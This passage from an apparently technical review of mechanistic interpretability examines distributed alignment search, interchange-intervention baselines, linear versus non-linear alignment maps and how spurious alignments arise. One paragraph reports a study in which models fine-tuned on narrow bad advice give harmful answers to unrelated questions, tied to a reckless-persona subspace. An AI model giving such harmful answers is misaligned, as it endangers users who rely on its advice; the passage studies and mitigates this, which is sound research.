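The objection therefore holds for the untrained Pythia models, whose perfect scores depended on names used to train the map. This is probably because an untrained model represents each name by an arbitrary random vector, so what the map learns about "Juana" doesn't apply to a new name. Training tends to make the model represent names in similar ways, so a map can then handle new ones.

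The same experiment supports the result for the trained model. If the rotation had only memorised its training names, it should have failed on new ones, as the maps on the untrained model did. The score therefore rules out memorisation, though it doesn't prove that the trained model uses the subspace in normal operation. Wu and colleagues found the same contrast in their checks on LLaMA and Alpaca, where the untrained model's alignment failed on new prompts and the trained model's held.

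Memorised items can't explain the equality results, however. The items there are random vectors, so practically every test item is new, and the non-linear map still scored above 80% on an untrained network. A further experiment suggests how much these maps can memorise. Sutter and colleagues fitted a non-linear map to the first-item algorithm on a trained equality network. With 1,000 training examples, the IIA on those examples was above 99%, but with 1,280,000 it stayed at or below 55%.

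The map that succeeded on the untrained equality network also had 1,280,000 training examples. It had probably learned a general way to compare two items, so the map itself was making the comparison that the algorithm attributes to the network. Testing on new items catches a map that has memorised its examples, but it can miss one that has learned to compute the variable, because a general method also works on new items.

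A rotation can do much less of this, because no linear function of two vectors can determine whether they are equal. But the network's later layers are non-linear, and a search for a rotation can exploit whatever they happen to compute. The rising scores in very wide random networks suggest that the search sometimes succeeds in this way.

### A fair search on the untrained network

A low score on an untrained network is reassuring only if the search had a real chance to succeed. On Pythia, Sutter and colleagues often saw the IIA stay low for a long time and then jump. In one run on the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the loss was flat between 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then fell suddenly. Training made two passes over a million interventions in batches of 256, which is about 7,800 steps. If they had stopped at 5,000, their baseline would have been much lower, and they might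 have concluded that the map was safe.

The two smallest models also needed higher numerical precision and a learning rate ten times as large for the search to converge. Researchers who tune their search on the trained network and then run it once with the same settings on an untrained one could easily miss an alignment that a little more tuning would have found.

Searches can fail on trained networks too. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five more versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random start. In one version that had learned the task, even the non-linear search found no good alignment. They attribute the failure to poor training of the map, since the other versions that learned the task aligned perfectly.

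The comparison is therefore fair only if the trained and untrained networks get the same subspace size, amount of tuning and number of attempts. Geiger and colleagues reported the best of three runs for their trained networks, so the matching baseline would be the best of three runs on an untrained network. The baseline should also cover several sets of random weights, because an accidental alignment in one random network may not occur in another.

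## Random subspaces and arbitrary labels as baselines

Running a search on an untrained network can show that the search is able to find variables that aren't there, but the score doesn't carry over reliably to the trained network. Other controls use the trained network and keep the subspace size k, but change either how the researcher picks the subspace or which answers the search has to produce.

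| Control | What it shares with the learned subspace | Explanation it rules out if it scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | size | replacing any k dimensions is enough |
| Largest-variance directions | size, use of the activations | replacing whatever varies most is enough |
| Search on arbitrary labels | size, activations, method of search | the search can produce any answers we ask for |

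### Three subspaces of eight dimensions

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the first two controls together in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They studied Qwen3-8B, a language model that can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. They trained it by reinforcement learning in the mode without reasoning, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose. They suspected that training had mostly reactivated the reasoning mode.

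To test this, they ran the original model on the same text in both modes and recorded the differences between the hidden states. At each layer, they built an 8-dimensional subspace from the average difference and the seven directions along which the differences otherwise varied most. They chose eight dimensions before seeing any results on the test problems.

They swapped values between two models instead of between two inputs. While the trained model wrote an answer, the original model processed the same tokens, and its values inside the subspace replaced the trained model's after every layer but the last. They also swapped in the other direction. One control subspace was spanned by the eight directions along which the activations varied most in the non-reasoning mode, and the other was random.

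| Subspace swapped | Trained model's accuracy (0.411 without a swap) | Change | Original model's accuracy (0.189 without a swap) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between modes | 0.244 | −0.167 | 0.300 | +0.111 |
| Largest variance | 0.361 | −0.050 | 0.244 | +0.056 |
| Random | 0.417 | +0.006 | 0.211 | +0.022 |

Each accuracy comes from 180 answers, two for each of 90 problems. Training raised the number of right answers from 34 to 74. Swapping the first subspace removed 30 of those 40 extra right answers, swapping the largest-variance subspace removed 9, and swapping the random subspace added one. A second sample from the trained model without any swap had 78 right answers, so a difference of one answer is within ordinary variation, and even a drop of 9 is not far outside it.

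Swapping eight arbitrary dimensions per layer is clearly not enough to produce the effect, and high-variance content explains at most a minor part of it. Some of that part may come from directions that the two subspaces share, because they overlapped by 8% to 22%, depending on the layer.

Zhu and colleagues tried two other sizes without running controls for either. The average difference alone (k = 1) removed 9 of the 40 answers. Using 16 dimensions transferred 24 answers, four more than 8 dimensions. The random 8-dimensional subspace also transferred four answers, so the experiment can't show whether the extra dimensions mattered.

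### Equal size, unequal share

A random subspace usually replaces much less of the state than a chosen one of the same size. If it has k of the state's d dimensions, its expected share of the squared difference is k/d, or about 0.2% for 8 of Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions. At the middle layer, the average difference between the two modes has a cosine of 0.70 with the average change that training made. That one direction holds about half the squared length of the average change (0.70² = 0.49), about 250 times the random subspace's expected share. The random control rules out the number of dimensions as an explanation, but not the amount replaced.

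The largest-variance control matches the amount more closely, but still only approximately, because the directions along which activations vary most may not be those along which the two models differ. For an interchange intervention, the strictest control on the amount is PCA on the differences $h_s - h_b$, which captures the largest possible share of them.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied the known tendency of models fine-tuned on narrow bad advice to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf extracted a subspace that separates reckless from cautious speakers and removed it from the hidden state throughout fine-tuning. The share of harmful answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension changed nothing. That control used the same layers and operation, but did not match how much of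 the hidden state each subspace holds. In a second experiment, Nadaf added a vector from the subspace to the original model's hidden state, and harmful answers rose to as much as 45.4%. A random vector of the same length had no such effect, so the size of the edit can't explain that increase.

Large ratios between learned and random effects need the same caution. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions (2026)* compared learned two-dimensional subspaces with 15 random ones per layer and found that the learned ones had effects 24 to 319 times larger. On average, a random subspace held 0.05% to 0.08% of the state. A learned subspace that held 5% would remove 60 to 100 times as much of the state, and that difference alone could produce a ratio within the reported range.

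One remedy is to divide each effect by the size of the subspace or the variance it holds, as *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) does. Huang and Hahn split GPT-2's hidden state into perpendicular subspaces using only the activations, then swapped each subspace in turn. If a subspace matches a variable, the effect of changing that variable should be concentrated there. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and approaches 1 when one has all the effect. As controls, they cut the state into blocks of the same sizes after a random rotation or along the principal components.

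In five tests, the random blocks had Gini coefficients between 0.32 and 0.39, although no block had any special content. After division by block size, these fell to between 0.10 and 0.16. Most of the apparent concentration arose because larger blocks replaced more of the state. The learned subspaces kept coefficients of 0.55 to 0.89 after the same correction. After division by variance, however, they scored 0.38 in one test, while one of the two PCA controls scored 0.51.

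### Equal size, unequal search

DAS keeps the best subspace it can find, whereas a random subspace is drawn without any selection. Suppose that hidden states have width 768, and that the differences between them and the output's response all lie along one direction. Swapping along a line at an angle φ to that direction then has cos²φ times the effect of copying the full hidden state. A random line gives 0.13% of the full effect on average, and the best of a million random lines typically gives about 3%. Gradient descent can come close to 100%, because each step uses the slope of the loss to turn the line toward that direction.

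Drawing more random subspaces therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. It gives a better estimate of how unselected subspaces perform, which is useful at k = 1, where the draws vary a lot. But it doesn't measure how well a search would score if the network did not contain the variable. This problem applies in full to DAS, and is smaller for Zhu and colleagues and for Huang and Hahn, who chose their subspaces from activations without training them on the network's answers.

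*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares its DAS subspaces with five random subspaces of the same size, a full copy, and the complement, which is everything outside the learned subspace. The complement is useful when k is small because it contains almost the whole state. If copying the complement leaves the answer unchanged and copying the subspace changes it, the amount replaced can't explain the difference. However, a subspace whose effect exceeds that of the full copy can produce the same pattern. The complement also doesn't measure what the search can achieve without the variable, because that requires a control with its own search.

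### Training the search on arbitrary labels

The idea of using arbitrary labels as a baseline comes from work on probes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving each word an arbitrary label and training a second probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus the second probe's accuracy on this control task.

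*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapts the control to interventions. In one of its tasks, the expected output is "he" for the base sentence and "she" for the source, or the reverse. The control task keeps the sentences but replaces "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give", which no sensible algorithm for choosing a pronoun would produce. DAS then has to find a direction that, when swapped, makes the model produce those words.

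All their swaps are one-dimensional. For each method, they trained on 400 pairs per task and tested on 100 others, scoring how far the swap moved the log odds towards the source's label. They took the best region of the sentence at each layer and averaged over layers. Selectivity is the same calculation applied to the real score minus the control score. These are the averages over 29 tasks for the smallest and largest of the nine Pythia models they tested:

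| Method | Score, 14M | Selectivity, 14M | Score, 6.9B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 1.04 | 1.24 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Direction of largest variance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS scores 9.95 on the largest model, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. Its lead is at most 2.48 when the baseline is instead DAS trained on arbitrary labels. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage of DAS comes from having access to the model's outputs during training.

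The table also gives a minimum for the DAS score on the control task, "dog" and "give". At each layer, selectivity is the largest gap between the real and control scores in any region, so it is at least as large as the gap in the region where the real task scored best. In those regions, the control score must average at least 9.95 − 2.48 = 7.47, three quarters of the real score. For the smallest model, the same calculation gives a minimum of 2.10, or 53% of the real score.

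The width grows from 128 to 4,096 between these two models while k stays at 1. The expected share that a random line replaces falls from 0.8% to 0.02%, and the number of free parameters rises from 127 to 4,095. The better fit to arbitrary labels therefore can't come from replacing more dimensions. The extra free parameters could explain it, although larger models also differ in other ways.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also describe an extreme case of the tilted swap. The source differs from the base by (1, 0), but the output responds only to the second coordinate. Copying the full source state does not change the output, but a swap along the diagonal changes the state by (0.5, 0.5) and the output by 0.5. In the same way, DAS can combine a direction in which "he" and "she" sentences differ with one that favours "dog" over "give", even if the model never connects the two.

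#### What the control tasks leave open

The comparison between methods is less even than the selectivity columns suggest. The probe, the class averages and the direction of largest variance don't depend on which words serve as labels. Renaming "he" and "she" leaves the two classes of sentences unchanged, so these methods choose the same direction on both tasks. The control has little to catch, and their selectivity stays close to their score. (The probe's selectivity can exceed its score because in some regions its swap moved the arbitrary labels the wrong way.)

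Their scores are also probably too low. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code swapped the token positions of base and source, which matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected this in five models, the median effect of the class averages on those tasks rose from 0.58–0.78 times the effect of a full copy to 0.96–0.98 times. DAS, retrained with the same correction, still had 1.9 to 3.7 times the effect of a full copy.

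Keeping the classes intact makes the control weaker than Hewitt and Liang's in one respect. DAS can succeed on "dog" and "give" by using a real difference between the two kinds of sentence, which the model may well represent. A high control score therefore shows that the search can attach new outputs to an existing distinction, but not that it can create one. Testing that would require assigning sentences to the two classes at random. With 400 pairs and 4,095 free parameters, even a one-dimensional search could probably memorise part of such an assignment, so the result would have to be checked on new sentences.

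Selectivity is also weak evidence about whether the network uses a particular place, and the baseline for that question is again a full copy. Tanyel and Ayvaz divide the published selectivity of DAS by that of a full copy. The median ratio ranges from 0.52 to 1.70 across the nine models and is above 1 only in the two smallest models. In the other seven, DAS was therefore no more selective than a full copy on the typical task.

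### The same search at every size

CausalGym runs its control at one size only, so it can't show how much of a rise in IIA between, say, k = 8 and k = 64 comes from the search. A fair comparison would repeat the controls at each size:

1. Choose the sizes before looking at any score.
2. At each size, run DAS on the real labels and on arbitrary ones, with the same base and source pairs, number of training steps, learning rate and restarts.
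3. Apply the same rule for picking the best run to both, and score both on fresh pairs.
4. At the same size, swap several random subspaces and the leading principal components of the differences.
5. Report every score and the gaps between them at each size, together with the scores for no swap and a full copy.

*Beyond the Readout (2026)*, a study of how models represent numbers in text and images, trained DAS for the same number of passes through the data at k = 16, 22 and 32, so a larger subspace couldn't score higher just because it was trained longer. DAS there starts from a random subspace within the leading principal components, so its score before the first update is a random baseline drawn from high-variance directions. Measuring this baseline takes almost no extra compute.

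*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models (2026)* fixed eight subspace sizes from 1 to 32 in advance, with no swap (k = 0) and a full copy (k = 192) as references. It selected one size on three networks and tested that size on three newly trained ones, without another sweep. This removes the advantage of trying several sizes and reporting the best.

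Another baseline is to run the same search with a rival algorithm instead of arbitrary labels. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics (2026)* did this for comparing metric lengths. The preferred algorithm has two variables, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. One rival has four variables, one for each number and each unit. The study ran DAS for each algorithm with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions in total, and the algorithms ranked the same at every size.

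When both algorithms have the same total number of dimensions, the rival has half as many per variable. But the preferred algorithm also scored higher when each variable in both had 512 dimensions, for a total of 1,024 in the preferred algorithm and 2,048 in the rival. A shortage of dimensions therefore doesn't explain the rival's lower score. The test assumes that the algorithms are equally easy to satisfy, which researchers can check by calculating how often a full copy passes for each.

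The full copy's score also matters for the other controls, because their gaps behave in opposite ways as k approaches d. For the letter variable in *MIB*'s multiple-choice questions, a full copy passes trivially, so at k = d the learned and random subspaces both score close to 100% and the gap between them is zero. A search trained to produce "dog" and "give" scores close to 0%, because a full copy produces the source's letter whatever the labels. The gap to the arbitrary-label control is then nearly 100 points, even though the search for the learned subspace has contributed nothing.

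## Why linear maps are thought to rule out spurious alignments

Many researchers treat linearity as the main safeguard against spurious alignments. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces the worry about such alignments to an older debate in the philosophy of mind. An early proposal was that a physical system runs a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states makes the transitions match. Critics replied with "triviality arguments" that, if any mapping is allowed, almost anything runs almost any computation. The obvious remedy is to restrict the mappings, and researchers in causal abstraction usually restrict them to linear ones.

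The case for allowing only linear maps rests largely on a proof and an experiment by Sutter and colleagues. They prove that an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any network that solves the task, but the proof needs non-linear maps. With linear functions, they write, "this problem does not arise". They also trained networks to run a known algorithm. Under linear maps, that algorithm aligned with the networks better than a rival did, while under non-linear maps both aligned well. If both points held in general, a high IIA from a rotation would be good evidence however many dimensions it swapped.

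Many researchers also believe that networks encode information in linear subspaces, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. If they are right, a linear map can find all of this information. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to believe a feature is encoded linearly, since language models seem to encode some features non-linearly.

### How a free map aligns any algorithm

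The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes the variables, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
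5. The network solves the task.

A layer of width 2 and an algorithm with one variable illustrate the construction. The map gives the hidden state of input n the coordinates (n, n), so either coordinate alone identifies the input. The first coordinate stands for the variable, and the second is spare. Replacing the variable's value in base input 3 with its value from source input 7 gives (7, 3). No input produces this state without a swap, because every natural state has two equal coordinates.

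The map can therefore send (7, 3) back to any unused hidden state. The two numbers identify the source and the base, which determine the algorithm's output, so we pick a hidden state from which the later layers produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Small changes to this state don't change the output, so infinitely many other states also work, enough to give every pair its own state and keep the map invertible. The natural states don't need this step because the network already answers correctly from them.

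The map is effectively a lookup table with an entry for every pair of inputs, so the network does not need to compute the variable anywhere. The proof also uses only one coordinate per variable (k = 1), so using a small subspace does not prevent spurious alignments if the map can take any form.

In practice, such a table may be very hard to learn. Sutter and colleagues checked the second assumption on the equality network with 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated the check with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state. But the closest states in the third layer were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.085 for the closest inputs. A map that must tell such states apart needs to be extremely intricate. This may be why their RevNets couldn't fit the first-item algorithm on the full training set. (The first assumption doesn't strictly hold for this task either,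 because its inputs are vectors of real numbers.)

### What a linear map cannot do

With a rotation, the state after a swap is

$$h' = (I-P)\,h_b + P\,h_s$$

The patched hidden state is the sum of one part from the base and one part from the source, so replacing source s with source t shifts it by $P(h_t-h_s)$, whatever the base. The linear map determines the patched states for all base-source pairs with k(d − k) numbers, whereas a lookup table can choose each one separately.

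At the last hidden layer, the restriction to linear maps rules out some alignments completely. In the equality network as Sutter and colleagues define it, only a linear function and a softmax follow the third hidden layer, so the network answers True when a weighted sum of that layer's activations, plus a constant, is above zero. After a linear swap, that sum equals f(b) + g(s), where f(b) depends only on the base and g(s) depends only on the source.

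Suppose the hypothesis is that this layer stores the left equality. The algorithm then predicts True when the source's left equality and the base's right equality have the same truth value. Take two bases, b₁ with the right equality true and b₂ with it false, and two sources, s₁ with the left equality true and s₂ with it false. The swaps must satisfy

$$f(b_1)+g(s_1)>0,\qquad f(b_2)+g(s_2)>0$$
$$f(b_1)+g(s_2)\le 0,\qquad f(b_2)+g(s_1)\le 0$$

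If all four swaps succeeded, the two sums in the first line would add up to a positive number, and the two in the second line would add up to zero or less. But both pairs have the same total, so at least one swap must fail, for any linear map and any k. If both equalities hold half the time, independently of each other, the IIA can't exceed 75%.

Rotations scored about 50% in this layer, while RevNets with ten blocks came close to 100% in all three layers, so linearity does exclude some alignments here. But the argument holds only if everything after the swap is linear. If non-linear layers follow, the network's answer no longer depends on a sum of separate contributions, and this limit no longer applies.

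### Rotations and other linear maps

DAS uses rotations, but some researchers allow any invertible matrix, which is a weaker restriction. For k = 1, the two formulas are

$$h' = h_b + u\,\big(u\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\qquad\text{(rotation)}$$
$$h' = h_b + v\,\big(w\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big),\quad w\cdot v=1\qquad\text{(invertible matrix)}$$

The dot product measures how the source differs from the base, and the vector in front of it gives the direction in which the swap pushes the state. A rotation has to use the same unit vector u for both, but an invertible matrix can measure along w and push along v, provided that w · v = 1. This doubles the number of free parameters from d − 1 to 2(d − 1), although the swap still replaces only one dimension. The invertible matrix can also push the state arbitrarily far, whereas a rotation never moves it farther than the distance between base and source.

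The extra freedom is enough for a linear counterpart to the theorem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider algorithms with one true-or-false variable and prove that some invertible linear map passes every interchange test if three conditions hold:

- One direction separates the hidden states for which the variable is true from those for which it is false.
- Another direction controls the output, so that a state far enough along it one way or the other gives the answer the algorithm predicts for that value.
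- The separated groups are tight enough that swaps between inputs with the same value don't change the answer.

The network doesn't have to connect the two directions in its own computation. The paper also proves a version for rotations under stricter conditions, and its experiments found spurious linear alignments in trained language models.

This theorem is narrower than the one from 2025 because it depends on where the hidden states lie. For example, the last layer of the equality network fails the second condition for the left equality. Pushing the hidden state in a given direction there favours the same answer for every base input, but the algorithm needs the answer to depend on the base input's right equality. Where the conditions hold, however, linearity doesn't prevent a spurious alignment.

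### Two networks with a known algorithm

The experiment in favour of linear maps is unusually informative because the researchers know which algorithm each network runs. The task is the earlier one with six items in three pairs. By the distributive law of logic, requiring the first two or the last two pairs to match is the same as requiring the middle pair and at least one of the outer pairs to match. The two forms give two algorithms:

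| Algorithm | First variable | Second variable | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | first and middle pairs both match | middle and last pairs both match | or |
| And-Or | middle pair matches | first or last pair matches | and |

Sutter and colleagues trained networks of width 24 to run one algorithm or the other. The method resembles DAS in reverse. They fixed in advance which neurons stand for each variable, 12 apiece in the second hidden layer, and trained the network's weights until swapping those neurons had the predicted effect. All the networks solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy. Sutter and colleagues then froze the weights and searched for both algorithms. These are the best scores of ten runs in that layer:

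| Network trained to run | Alignment map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Rotation | near 100% | about 75% |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | near 100% | near 100% |
| And-Or | Rotation | about 65% | near 100% |
| And-Or | RevNet | 100% | 100% |

The rotations identified the right algorithm both times, and the RevNets couldn't distinguish the two. An example suggests how a RevNet can score so well for the wrong algorithm. Suppose the middle pair doesn't match in either of two base inputs, while the first pair matches in one and neither outer pair matches in the other. Both variables of And-Or-And are false for both bases, so a layer that held only those variables would be in the same state for both. If a matching middle pair is then swapped in from a source input, And-Or predicts True for the first base and False for the second, which no map could produce from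 identical states. The layer must therefore retain some information about the outer pairs that And-Or-And does not use at that point, and the RevNet must have used it to produce the answer And-Or predicts.

With rotations, the wrong algorithm still scores fairly high. Sutter and colleagues sampled the pairs so that the swap should change the answer half the time, so always keeping the base input's answer scores 50%. A researcher who tested only And-Or on the first network would find 75%, 25 points above that baseline, and might report partial support for an algorithm the network wasn't trained to run. Some of that gain may be legitimate, because the two algorithms agree on many swaps. The experiment therefore supports comparing rival algorithms under the same linear search more than trusting a single high score.

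It also tests linear maps on an easy case, because the training put each variable in its own block of neurons, and even the unrotated neurons identified the right algorithm. With two blocks of 12 neurons in a layer of width 24, a rotation has only 144 free parameters, compared with 1,280,000 training interventions. On networks trained in the ordinary way, the results with rotations favoured And-Or, especially in the later layers, where the IIA for And-Or-And fell towards 50%. Those networks weren't trained to use a particular algorithm, so there is no known answer to check this result against.

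### What width gives a single direction

A linear map at k = 1 can have a lot of capacity if the network is wide. Suppose we want a direction w and a constant c such that w · h + c is 1 for some hidden states and −1 for the others. Each hidden state gives one linear equation, and there are d + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), up to d + 1 equations have a solution. At width 4,096, a single direction can therefore separate 4,097 such hidden states into any two groups.

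Beyond d + 1 points, this capacity runs out fairly quickly. With 2(d + 1) points, a linear separator can fit exactly half of all possible labellings, and with several times as many it can fit almost none. The usual reply to the objection is that training pairs far outnumber dimensions. This is true of some of the studies discussed so far, but not all:

| Search | Width | Training pairs or interventions | Per dimension |
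|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, Geiger and colleagues | 16 | 640,000 | 40,000 |
| Names in Pythia-410M, Sutter and colleagues | 1,024 | 1,000,000 | 977 |
| Prices in Alpaca, Wu and colleagues | 4,096 | 20,000 | 4.9 |
| Carry digit, Dalton | 4,096 | 1,024 | 0.25 |
| Grammar in Pythia-6.9B, Arora and colleagues | 4,096 | 400 | 0.10 |
| Colour questions, *MIB* | 896 to 4,096 | about 300 | 0.07 to 0.33 |

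Each pair contributes two hidden states, a base and a source, but the searches in the last three rows still had fewer training states than dimensions. If those states are in general position, then for any true-or-false variable, some direction could separate them by its value, even if the values were assigned by coin toss.

To pass an interchange test, a map must separate the inputs, and the swap must also change the output in the way the algorithm predicts. With a rotation, the same direction has to do both. This is an advantage over probes, which only have to separate the inputs. But when there are fewer training states than dimensions, some directions are perpendicular to all the differences among those states. We can add any of them to w without changing how w separates the training inputs. If the later layers respond to one of these directions, the search can tilt w towards it and get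 some of the required effect on the output.

Testing on new input pairs detects a direction that only separates arbitrary groups, because such a direction would sort new inputs correctly only by chance. But a spurious alignment can pass this test if the hidden state contains a real distinction between inputs that the network doesn't use for the task. A direction that tracks such a distinction will sort new inputs as well as old ones, so adding more training pairs doesn't remove the problem.

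The rotations on Pythia whose IIA exceeded the model's own accuracy are a more direct sign that linear searches can add something the model hadn't computed. If a rotation only moved a variable that the model had already computed, we'd expect the model to make about as many mistakes after the swap as before.

### When a change of coordinates preserves meaning

Linearity is only one possible restriction on the maps. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger prove a theorem that gives a different one. They start from a correct alignment in which each variable has its own block of coordinates, and ask which invertible changes of coordinates are guaranteed to keep it correct.

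They prove that we can re-express each block in any invertible way, linear or not, and then reorder the coordinates without breaking any exact abstraction built on those blocks, as long as we keep track of where each block went. Any other invertible change breaks at least one of those abstractions, though it may leave others intact.

Their counterexample has two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, in separate blocks. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂ = x₂. This change loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁ instead of setting a coordinate to a fixed value. Reading x₁ also requires both new coordinates.

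In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues apply a similar change of variables to a circuit for hierarchical equality. The circuit stores whether the left pair of inputs is equal, along with the final answer. Comparing those two values gives whether the right pair is equal, so an invertible translation turns the circuit into one that stores the result for each pair. If we allowed every such translation, we could credit the first circuit with a variable that it never stores separately.

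The translations in these examples fail because they mix the blocks, and a linear map can do that too. With real numbers, the linear change to (x₁ + x₂, x₂) fails in the same way as the binary one, because setting x₁ to 0 again means copying the second coordinate into the first. A non-linear change inside one block does not cause this problem. Linearity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of coordinates to preserve a block's causal meaning.

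For DAS, the theorem confirms that the choice of axes within a subspace doesn't matter, whatever k is. It can't show whether the search found the right subspace, because it assumes an exact abstraction. In a small accompanying experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained a reference autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) and ten others on synthetic data with two concepts, each in a two-dimensional block. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to keep. Edits to a concept in the reference model carried over to all four, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction.

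Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, study how to find the abstraction, which is assumed as given in this theorem. They prove that an existing causal-discovery algorithm can recover an abstraction from data if the system's causal graph has low rank, as it might when many neurons play similar roles. This condition restricts the network's structure rather than the form of an alignment map. They confirmed the result in simulations where they knew the correct abstraction, but for a trained network that does arithmetic they could only inspect the learned abstractions qualitatively.

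## Spurious alignments in one or two dimensions

A search at k = 1 can reach a high IIA for a variable that the network never uses, even though the search replaces only one dimension and has few free parameters. A hidden state with two coordinates is enough to show how this can happen.

### A swap along a tilted line

A hypothetical language model has just read the subject of a sentence, such as "the man" or "the woman", and has to continue with "is" or "are". Its hidden state has two coordinates, (a, b). The first stores gender, with a = −2 for masculine subjects and a = 2 for feminine ones, but the later layers don't use it. The second determines the verb, which is "are" if b > 0 and "is" otherwise. All the subjects are singular, and b = −1 for every input.

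The hypothesised algorithm, chosen to be absurd, stores the subject's gender and outputs a plural verb if the subject is feminine. For a masculine base, (−2, −1), and a feminine source, (2, −1), the algorithm predicts a plural verb after the swap.

| Part replaced | New hidden state | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (k = 0) | (−2, −1) | singular |
| Gender coordinate (k = 1) | (2, −1) | singular |
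| 45-degree line (k = 1) | (0, 1) | plural |
| Both coordinates (k = 2) | (2, −1) | singular |

The difference between the two states is (4, 0), and its projection onto the 45-degree line is (2, 2). The swap therefore raises b from −1 to 1, even though base and source have the same b. Copying both coordinates also adds the rest of the difference, (2, −2), which brings b back to −1, so full replacement doesn't have the effect that the one-dimensional swap creates. In a wider network, spare directions can fill the rest of a larger subspace, so the same effect can occur at any subspace size up to k = d − 1.

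The swap also works with a feminine base and a masculine source. The state ends up at (0, −3), which gives a singular verb, as predicted. The swap works for two masculine inputs too, but it fails for two feminine inputs, because the state stays at (2, −1) and the verb stays singular. A researcher who tests only pairs that differ in gender would therefore report an IIA of 100%.

An easy check here is to use the same input as both base and source. A swap then changes nothing under any invertible map, so the network gives its ordinary answer. This exposes an algorithm that gets the network's ordinary behaviour wrong, but it can't expose a false account of how the network solves a task.

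Now suppose the model stores gender more faintly, with a = ±0.5. The difference is (1, 0), and the 45-degree swap gives (0, −0.5), so the verb stays singular. No other angle makes it plural, because b has to rise by more than 1. A swap along a line at angle φ raises b by sin φ cos φ times the length of the difference, which is at most 0.5 here.

An invertible matrix avoids this limit. A one-dimensional linear swap can then measure along w = (1, 0) and push along v = (1, 2). The masculine base becomes (−0.5, −1) + (1, 2) = (0.5, 1), which gives a plural verb. However weakly the model stores gender, a large enough second component in v compensates.

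### The interpretability illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described the rotation version of this mechanism and called it an interpretability illusion. A direction like a is *disconnected*, meaning that activations along it vary between inputs but can't affect the output. A direction like b is *dormant*, meaning that activations along it could change the output but hardly vary among the inputs under study. A swap along the sum of the two directions uses the variation in the disconnected one to activate the dormant one.

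They looked for the illusion in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, where the variable is whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information into the main hidden state, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP of layer 8 lies between them, and its 3,072 neurons had seemed to play no significant part. A matrix turns their activations into 768 numbers before the model adds them to the main hidden state. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore can't affect anything later, so DAS has many disconnected directions available.

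Makelov and colleagues trained one-dimensional swaps in this block and in the main hidden state after layer 8. They tested them on new names and sentence templates, with pairs that differed only in the order of the names. A successful swap makes GPT-2 prefer the wrong name:

| Part replaced | Fall in the log odds of the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
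| MLP: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all 3,072 neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Main hidden state: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Main hidden state: same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Main hidden state: all 768 dimensions | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(In the main hidden state, no direction is disconnected from everything later, so they removed the part that three name-selecting heads don't read.)

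In the main hidden state, all three swaps have similar effects on the log odds. In the MLP, swapping along the learned direction removes almost half of GPT-2's preference for the right name, while copying the whole block slightly strengthens it. Most of the learned direction's effect disappears without its disconnected part.

The effect hardly depends on k, since it was only slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the MLP evidently doesn't need to have learned anything about names.

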